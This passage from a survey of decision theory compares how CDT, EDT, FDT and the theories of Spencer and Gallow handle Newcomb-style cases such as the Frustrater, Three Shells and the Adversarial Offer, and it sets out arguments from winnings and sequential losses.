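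### The same argument against EDT

Lewis thought the dispute over winnings was a standoff. A predictor can announce a reward for people who go against CDT, but can't convincingly announce one for people who go against EDT, because EDT recommends any choice that the agent believes will come with a large enough reward. Lewis regretted that two-boxers had no equivalent taunt.

Wells claims to have found one, in a case with two stages. A fair coin toss decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent must take the box, and can either pay $3,000 for it or have it for free. Before that, she may look at a light, or pay $2,000 to avoid looking. A reliable predictor has set the light as follows:

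| | Predicted: pays for the box | Predicted: takes it free |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | Coin toss | On |
| Invoice in the box | Coin toss decides nothing: off | On or off by coin toss |

The coin tosses in the table are separate from the one that filled the box. Suppose the light is on. If the predictor foresaw that she would pay, the box must contain the cheque. If the predictor foresaw that she would take it free, the box has a two-thirds chance of containing the cheque.

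Suppose that the predictor is perfect and the agent follows EDT. If she sees that the light is on, paying for the box gives her a certain gain of $3,000, while taking it free has an expected value of ⅔ × $6,000 − ⅓ × $4,000, or about $2,667. So she pays. If she sees that the light is off, paying gives her an expected loss of about $3,667, while taking the box free gives her a certain loss of $4,000, so she pays in this case too. Before she looks, however, paying has an expected loss of $2,000 and taking the box free has an expected gain of $1,000. She therefore spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, and then takes the box free. An agent who follows CDT takes the box free whether the light is on or off, and has no reason to avoid looking.

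Over many rounds, the follower of EDT loses $1,000 a month on average and the follower of CDT gains $1,000. A fair coin determined the box's contents for both, so Wells concludes that the difference shows that EDT is irrational. One defence is that the follower of EDT would do equally well if she could commit herself in advance to taking the box for free. Wells replies that the follower of CDT can't commit herself either, and still does better.

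Ahmed responds in *Equal opportunities in Newcomb's problem and elsewhere* (2020) that Wells hasn't described a single decision problem in which EDT does worse with the same opportunities. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) explains the objection: the two agents aren't in the same situation at the first stage, because they expect different things of their later selves. Winnings do seem irrelevant if people face different choices, as in Wolfgang Schwarz's example of a dinner where supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu and supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. But Weatherson points out that one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem also have different expectations, about what is in the opaque box. If different expectations make a comparison unfair, the original argument for one-boxing fails too.

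Weatherson adds a case that avoids Ahmed's objection. A player sees the result of a coin toss and says "up" or "down", and a demon who has predicted the player's strategy then guesses the result. Everyone should say "up" after heads. After tails, EDT recommends "down", and its followers average 42 units over the whole game. Gallow's version of CDT recommends "up" after tails as well, so the player's word gives the demon no clue to the result. Followers of this theory average 127. Most of that advantage comes from a payoff of 400 when the demon guesses wrongly after heads. If that payoff were below 60, followers of EDT would do better, although neither theory's advice would change.

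Weatherson concludes that supporters of EDT can't coherently argue from winnings, but doesn't extend this to theories like FDT, which can take into account what it would have been best to adopt from the start. The Semi-Frustrater is less vulnerable to this criticism because its winnings don't depend on a payoff in another part of the game where the theories agree.

### Paying to lose

In the cases discussed so far, followers of CDT only win less than they could have. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which followers of CDT lose their own money on average. In the *Adversarial Offer*, a buyer may purchase one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy, and her predictions are 75 per cent accurate.

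At least one box contains money whatever the seller predicted, so the buyer's credences that each box is full add up to at least 1. He must therefore give one of the boxes at least an even chance of being full, so buying it has a U-value of at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Under CDT, he should buy. But whichever box he buys has only a 25 per cent chance of containing $3, so he should expect to lose $0.25, and under EDT he should walk away.

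This loss is hard to blame on a lack of opportunity, since he could have kept his dollar. The seller does not need to be especially good at predicting, either. If she predicts his choice correctly 60 per cent of the time, she can profit on average by putting any amount between $2 and $2.50 in the box she expects him not to buy. A causalist can still object that the loss is only an expected loss, and that the two theories disagree about how to calculate expectations.

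Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a stage. The seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A follower of CDT knows that he would buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 by doing so, so he pays. He loses $0.20 for certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

CDT's advice also changes over time in Newcomb's problem, where it recommends committing to one box before the predictor scans the agent and taking both boxes afterwards. Causalists can explain that change, because the scan ends the agent's influence over the money. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that no such event separates Monday from Tuesday. An agent who used CDT to choose whole plans would refuse to pay on Monday but would still buy a box on Tuesday.

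*Frustration and Delay*, the case in which CDT turns down $1,000 to take a box immediately, supports a stronger argument from winnings. People with either brain signature are equally likely to accept the $1,000, so those who accept and those who refuse find the million in box A equally often. Since accepting changes nothing else, those who accept end up $1,000 richer on average. This comparison meets even Wells's strict standard of equal circumstances. A causalist might reply that she would accept the money if she could commit to a particular box, but Wells rejects the same excuse when followers of EDT make it.

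### Why a sure loss might be rational

Spencer rejects CDT but doesn't think that losing money over a sequence of choices proves an agent irrational. Spencer's example is Ahmed's Insurance. A transparent box contains $10. An opaque box contains $50 if a reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box, and a debt of $50 if it predicted that she would take both. After choosing, but before looking inside, she must make one of two bets. She can risk $75 to win $25 if the prediction was correct, or risk $25 to win $75 if it was wrong.

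| | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds −$50 |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bets on a correct prediction | $75 | −$125 |
| One box, bets on a wrong prediction | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bets on a correct prediction | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bets on a wrong prediction | $135 | −$65 |

If the predictor is 90 per cent reliable, any sensible theory tells the agent to bet that it was correct. Suppose she follows CDT, knows she will make this bet, and thinks the two states of the opaque box are equally likely. She then assigns a U-value of −$25 to taking one box and −$15 to taking both. She takes both and is certain to lose $15, although another sequence of choices would have guaranteed her a gain of $25.

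Spencer compares the agent's earlier and later selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither defected. The earlier self does better by taking both boxes, whichever bet the later self makes. The later self, who has evidence about the prediction, does better by betting that it was correct. Spencer considers both choices rational, even though together they guarantee a loss.

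This defence doesn't work for Two Rooms, where an agent accepts $35 to avoid facing the Frustrater. If she thinks the boxes are equally likely to hold the $100, her earlier and later selves agree that every plan that involves facing the Frustrater is better than taking the $35. The two selves also agree in *Frustration and Delay*. If the agent thinks the boxes are equally likely to hold the million, both selves prefer taking the $1,000 and then a box to taking a box now, so a conflict between them can't explain why she turns down the money.

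## Whether one theory can take both boxes and the envelope

Some decision theorists think that a rational agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater. CDT recommends only the first choice, and EDT and FDT recommend only the second, so these theorists need another theory.

### When U can guide a choice

Spencer and Wells think that, despite the Frustrater, U is the right quantity to maximize whenever the agent can be guided by it. To be guided by it, she needs *stable access* to it. An agent has stable access to a quantity if she can know that some option maximizes it, and can still know this on the supposition that she chooses that option.

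In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows that taking both boxes maximizes U, and supposing that she will take them doesn't change that. In the Frustrater, she may know that taking box A maximizes U, but box B looks better once she supposes that she will take box A, so she can't know both what she will choose and that her choice maximizes U.

According to Spencer and Wells, an agent who has stable access to U must maximize it. This rule doesn't apply to the Frustrater, so it removes CDT's objection to the envelope without recommending the envelope. A causalist could follow Armendt and reply that U guides an agent given whatever beliefs she has at the moment, and that she needs no other guidance.

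### The Objective Argument

Spencer and Wells still favour taking both boxes, but they can't appeal to the rule against dominated options, which they gave up over the Semi-Frustrater. Their replacement, the *Objective Argument*, starts from the difference between what is objectively best and what it is rational to choose. In their example of a middle box with $9 and two outer boxes, the objectively best choice is the outer box with $10, but an agent who doesn't know which box that is should take the $9. The argument concerns the rare cases where she does know what is best:

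1. If an agent can know that one option would pay more than any other, and can still know this on the supposition that she chooses it, she must choose it.
2. In Newcomb's problem, she can know this about taking both boxes.
3. So she must take both boxes.

The supposition matters in a case with four boxes. Two open boxes, one on the left and one on the right, contain $9 each. Beside each is a closed box, and one of the closed boxes contains $10 while the other is empty. A reliable predictor put the $10 on the right if it expected the agent to choose a box on the left, and on the left if it expected her to choose one on the right. An agent who expects to take the left-hand $9 may know that the closed box on the right contains $10. But if she supposes that she will take that box, she should think it is empty, so Spencer and Wells tell her to take $9.

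A one-boxer could resist the argument by denying that the objectively best option is the one that would actually pay most. Ahmed suggested to Spencer and Wells an alternative measure that they call e-actual value, which is the V-value an option would have if the agent knew every fact that her choice gives her no evidence about. They test it on the Frustrater. Suppose that box A in fact contains $100. Box A then seems to be objectively the best choice, even if the agent can't know it. But her choice is evidence about how the predictor divided the money, so Ahmed's measure leaves out the actual division and ranks the envelope first, although it holds only $40.

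That is a serious problem for Ahmed's measure, but one-boxers can also reject the argument's first premise. They can agree that the two boxes together contain $1,000 more, and that the agent knows this, but deny that it settles what she should do. Spencer and Wells call their premise "virtually undeniable", though it is close to what one-boxers have always denied. The argument is more useful for giving two-boxers a replacement for dominance than for changing anyone's mind.

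### Why no independent quantity fits

Perhaps some quantity other than U or V fits all the judgements, but a natural candidate, a weighted average of the two, fails even in the two original cases because no fixed weights work for both. In Newcomb's problem with a 99 per cent predictor, the average is higher for taking both boxes only if V gets less than about 0.1 per cent of the weight. In the Frustrater with a 90 per cent predictor, the average is higher for the envelope only if V gets at least 24 per cent, even when the agent is evenly balanced between the boxes.

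Spencer proves a more general result. A quantity is *independent* if its ranking of two options doesn't depend on what other options are available. Height is independent, because a tall person is taller than a short one no matter who else is in the room. U, V and fixed averages of them are also independent.

Suppose that the rational options are always the ones that maximize some independent quantity Q. In the Semi-Frustrater, it is rational to press the white button with the left hand but not with the right, so Q must be higher for the left hand. If the black button and its box are removed, Q is still higher for the left hand, because Q is independent. But the agent now has only two options, and using the right hand pays $5 more wherever the money is. This is a small Newcomb problem, in which using the left hand is merely evidence that the white box is full. Anyone who takes both boxes in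 Newcomb's problem should use the right hand here, so no independent quantity gives all the right answers.

The proof assumes that removing the black box leaves everything else unchanged, including how likely the white box is to be full given each hand. It also relies on the judgement about the left hand, so someone who accepts the envelope but insists on the right hand can reject the conclusion. The conclusion also conflicts with the principle that an option that is rational on a long menu is still rational on any shorter menu that includes it. A follower of CDT or EDT who finds that principle more convincing can reject the conclusion and infer that one of the judgements is wrong.

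### V-ratificationism and Three Shells

*V-ratificationism*, which Spencer traces to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, avoids the proof because whether an option is ratifiable depends on the alternatives. On this theory, an agent should choose the ratifiable option with the highest V-value or, if no option is ratifiable, the option with the highest V-value overall. She therefore takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where that is the only ratifiable option, and the envelope in the Frustrater, where no option is ratifiable. She also uses her left hand in the Semi-Frustrater and her right hand when there is only one button.

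It goes wrong in *Three Shells*, a case from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A reliable predictor has put money under three shells, and the agent must choose one. These are the amounts in Spencer and Wells's version:

| | Predicted: J | Predicted: K | Predicted: L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell J | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| Shell K | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| Shell L | $0 | $10 | $9 |

Only shell J is ratifiable, because an agent who supposes she will take K expects a dollar more under L, and vice versa. V-ratificationism therefore requires her to take J whatever she believes. Suppose the predictor is perfect and she gives herself a 10 per cent chance of choosing J and a 45 per cent chance each of choosing K and L. Then J has a U-value of $0.10, while K and L each have a U-value of $8.55. Under the theory, she must accept $1 when she could have $9, merely to avoid regretting that she missed one more dollar.

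### Spencer's rational pluralism

Spencer's own proposal gives up the search for a single quantity. U uses complete descriptions of everything outside the agent's control up to the moment of choice. One can make these descriptions less complete by leaving out the most recent events, then earlier ones, and finally the laws of nature. If k ranges over the descriptions at level j, each level has its own quantity:

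Uⱼ(a) = Σₖ C(k) V(ak)

Here V(ak) is what the agent expects from option a if description k is true. With complete descriptions this quantity is U, and with empty ones it is V. An option *stably maximizes* a quantity if it maximizes it both on the agent's present credences and on the supposition that she chooses that option. On Spencer's *rational pluralism*, an option is rational if it stably maximizes the most fine-grained of these quantities that at least one option stably maximizes.

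In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes stably maximizes U itself, so she doesn't need to consider anything else. In the Frustrater, any description that includes the prediction fixes where the money is. The values of the boxes then add up to $100, and no option is stable. A description that stops before the prediction includes only the predictor's reliability. If the predictor is 90 per cent reliable, each box is worth $7.50 and the envelope $40. These values don't change when she supposes that she will take the envelope, so she takes it.

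Spencer prefers fine-grained quantities because maximizing them should bring the agent more value. In a simulation of 15,000 random decision problems with four options each, U scored 1 on average, the next quantity scored 0.978, and the rest scored progressively lower, down to 0.964 for V. But the score is a U-value, so U was bound to come first, and a follower of EDT has no reason to accept this way of scoring. The simulation supports only Spencer's ordering of the remaining quantities.

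A simpler rule would use U in stable problems and V in unstable ones, but Spencer rejects it because of the *Meta-Frustrater*. In this variant of the Semi-Frustrater, one of two minions hides the $100. One minion predicts the agent's choice of box correctly 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, whichever hand she uses. An almost perfect predictor has already assigned the better minion if it expected her to use her right hand, and the worse one if it expected her to use her left. As in the Semi-Frustrater, the V-values are about $15 for the right hand and $50 for the left. But against either minion, using the right hand pays $5 more, and using the left is only evidence that she faces the worse minion. Spencer's theory recommends the right hand because it uses descriptions that include the choice of minion but not the minion's prediction.

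This answer depends on the order of events. If the minions made their predictions first, the theory would recommend the left hand. Spencer is unsure whether that is a mistake, and would rather change how the descriptions lose detail than abandon the theory.

### Comparing options in pairs

In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow proposes a theory that doesn't depend on the order of past events. It compares two options the way the two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue does. Let I(x, y) be how much more the agent expects x to pay than y, supposing that she takes x. She prefers x to y if I(x, y) is larger than I(y, x). David James Barnett and Abelard Podgorski use the same rule for choices between two options.

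This rule favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In the Frustrater with a perfect predictor, a box scores −$40 against the envelope and the envelope scores −$10 against a box, so the rule favours the envelope by $30. These comparisons don't depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each option. In Three Shells, an agent who follows the rule therefore takes K or L even if she is almost certain that she will take J. Under Spencer's theory, she should take J if she is that confident.

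With three or more options, the comparisons can form a cycle. In one of Gallow's examples, P beats Q by 115, Q beats R by 80, and R beats P by 15. Barnett's theory leaves the agent with these cyclic preferences. Gallow thinks they are irrational and that the agent should work down from the largest difference, dropping any preference that would complete a cycle. In this example, the agent drops the preference for R over P and chooses P.

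This also explains the preference for the left hand in the Semi-Frustrater. There, a left-handed press beats a right-handed press of the other button by $70, while a right-handed press beats a left-handed press of the same button by only $10. These preferences form a cycle, and breaking it at one of the $10 differences ranks a left-handed press first. With only one button, there is no cycle, and the right-handed press ranks first.

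Spencer objects that the pairwise rule can forbid an agent to take an option she knows she will take and knows is best. Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, replies that CDT and Spencer's own theory can also forbid such a choice when the alternative has a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

Another drawback involves the principle that, when comparing two bets, one can ignore any event outside one's control on which they come out equal. This principle seems reasonable, and CDT keeps it, but Gallow proves in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* that no plausible theory can keep it if the theory's advice is unaffected by the agent's credences about her own choice.

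### Doubling the money

Spencer's theory and Gallow's both recommend taking both boxes and the envelope. Borchert and Spencer argue that neither theory succeeds, and they begin by changing the amounts. In the *Doubled Frustrater*, the boxes contain $200 between them and the envelope still contains $40. If the predictor foresaw a box, the $200 is in the other one, and if it foresaw the envelope, each box contains $100. With a perfect predictor, Gallow's comparison is:

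I(box, envelope) = $0 − $40 = −$40

I(envelope, box) = $40 − $100 = −$60

The box is now ahead by $20. (The archived copy of the paper swaps the labels in this calculation, but its conclusion is right.) The verdict changes when the boxes contain more than $160 between them, because the envelope-taker then misses out on more than $40.

Borchert and Spencer object that if taking the envelope was rational before, it was because the predictor would leave the chosen box empty, and the predictor still does. Gallow could accept the result, as the two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue accepted ending up poorer. But then the theory recommends the envelope in the original Frustrater only because of the amounts of money involved, which is not why people favour it.

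### The Newcomb Frustrater

The next part of the argument is a small Newcomb problem. An agent can take an envelope containing at least $40 for free, or pay $20 for it. A reliable predictor added another $40 if it predicted that she would pay. People who pay usually end up with $60, while those who don't usually get $40. But paying wastes $20 whatever is in the envelope, so a two-boxer should take it for free.

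The *Newcomb Frustrater* combines this with the Doubled Frustrater. One predictor divides the $200 between the boxes, treating both ways of getting the envelope alike. Another adds $40 to the envelope and to each box if it predicts that the agent will pay.

| | Predicted: box A | Predicted: box B | Predicted: free envelope | Predicted: pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes box A | $0 | $200 | $100 | $140 |
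| Takes box B | $200 | $0 | $100 | $140 |
| Takes the envelope free | $40 | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Pays $20 for the envelope | $20 | $20 | $20 | $60 |

If the predictors are perfect, the V-values are $0 for each box, $40 for the free envelope and $60 for paying, so an agent who follows EDT pays. The better box's U-value is always at least $60 higher than the free envelope's, so an agent who follows CDT takes a box.

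No weighted average of U and V ranks the free envelope first, even if the weights can change from problem to problem. If α is the weight on V, paying beats the free envelope by 20α − 20(1 − α), which is positive when α is above 0.5. The better box beats the free envelope by at least 60(1 − α) − 40α, which is positive when α is below 0.6. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions.

Gallow's theory recommends taking a box, which is $20 better than taking the envelope for free and $60 better than paying. Spencer's theory recommends paying. The prediction that divides the $200 comes before the one that rewards paying, so any description that includes the reward also includes the division, and no option is stable under such a description. Once the descriptions leave out both predictions, paying is best. Borchert and Spencer describe a variant with the same U-values and V-values in which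 the first prediction determines only the envelope's contents. In that variant, Spencer's theory recommends taking the envelope for free. It is hard to see why the order of the predictions should matter so much.

Borchert and Spencer argue that taking the free envelope is rational in the small Newcomb problem and in the Doubled Frustrater, so it should be rational when the two are combined. On Gallow's theory, it isn't rational in the Doubled Frustrater, and on Spencer's, the verdicts don't carry over to the combination. Spencer's response is easier to defend than it looks, because anyone who accepts the independence proof already thinks that changing the menu can change which of two options is rational, and so can't assume that verdicts carry over when problems are combined. Still, neither a box that will be empty nor a $20 payment that adds nothing to the envelope is an attractive alternative.

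People who are happy to take one box don't face this difficulty. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, an undated blog post defending FDT, uses a generalized Frustrater to argue that every theory must give up something plausible. CDT gives up the post's Guarantee Principle, a version of Spencer's Guaranteed Principle. EDT recommends taking one box, even though it would recommend taking both if the agent learned what was in the opaque one, whatever that was. FDT sometimes recommends an option that is certain to turn out worse. For example, it can recommend that an agent save $100 by taking a box she can see contains a bomb, if a predictor would almost never have put the bomb there for someone who chooses that way.

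The table assumes that the predictors in the last two cases are perfect and that predictions depend on the agent's way of deciding. Entries with asterisks follow from the theories' definitions, and the others come from the works discussed above.

| | Newcomb's problem | Frustrater | Doubled Frustrater | Newcomb Frustrater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | A box | A box* | A box |
| EDT | One box | Envelope | Envelope | Pays $20 |
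| FDT | One box | Envelope* | Envelope* | Pays $20* |
| Gallow | Both boxes | Envelope | A box | A box |
| Spencer | Both boxes | Envelope | Envelope | Pays $20 |
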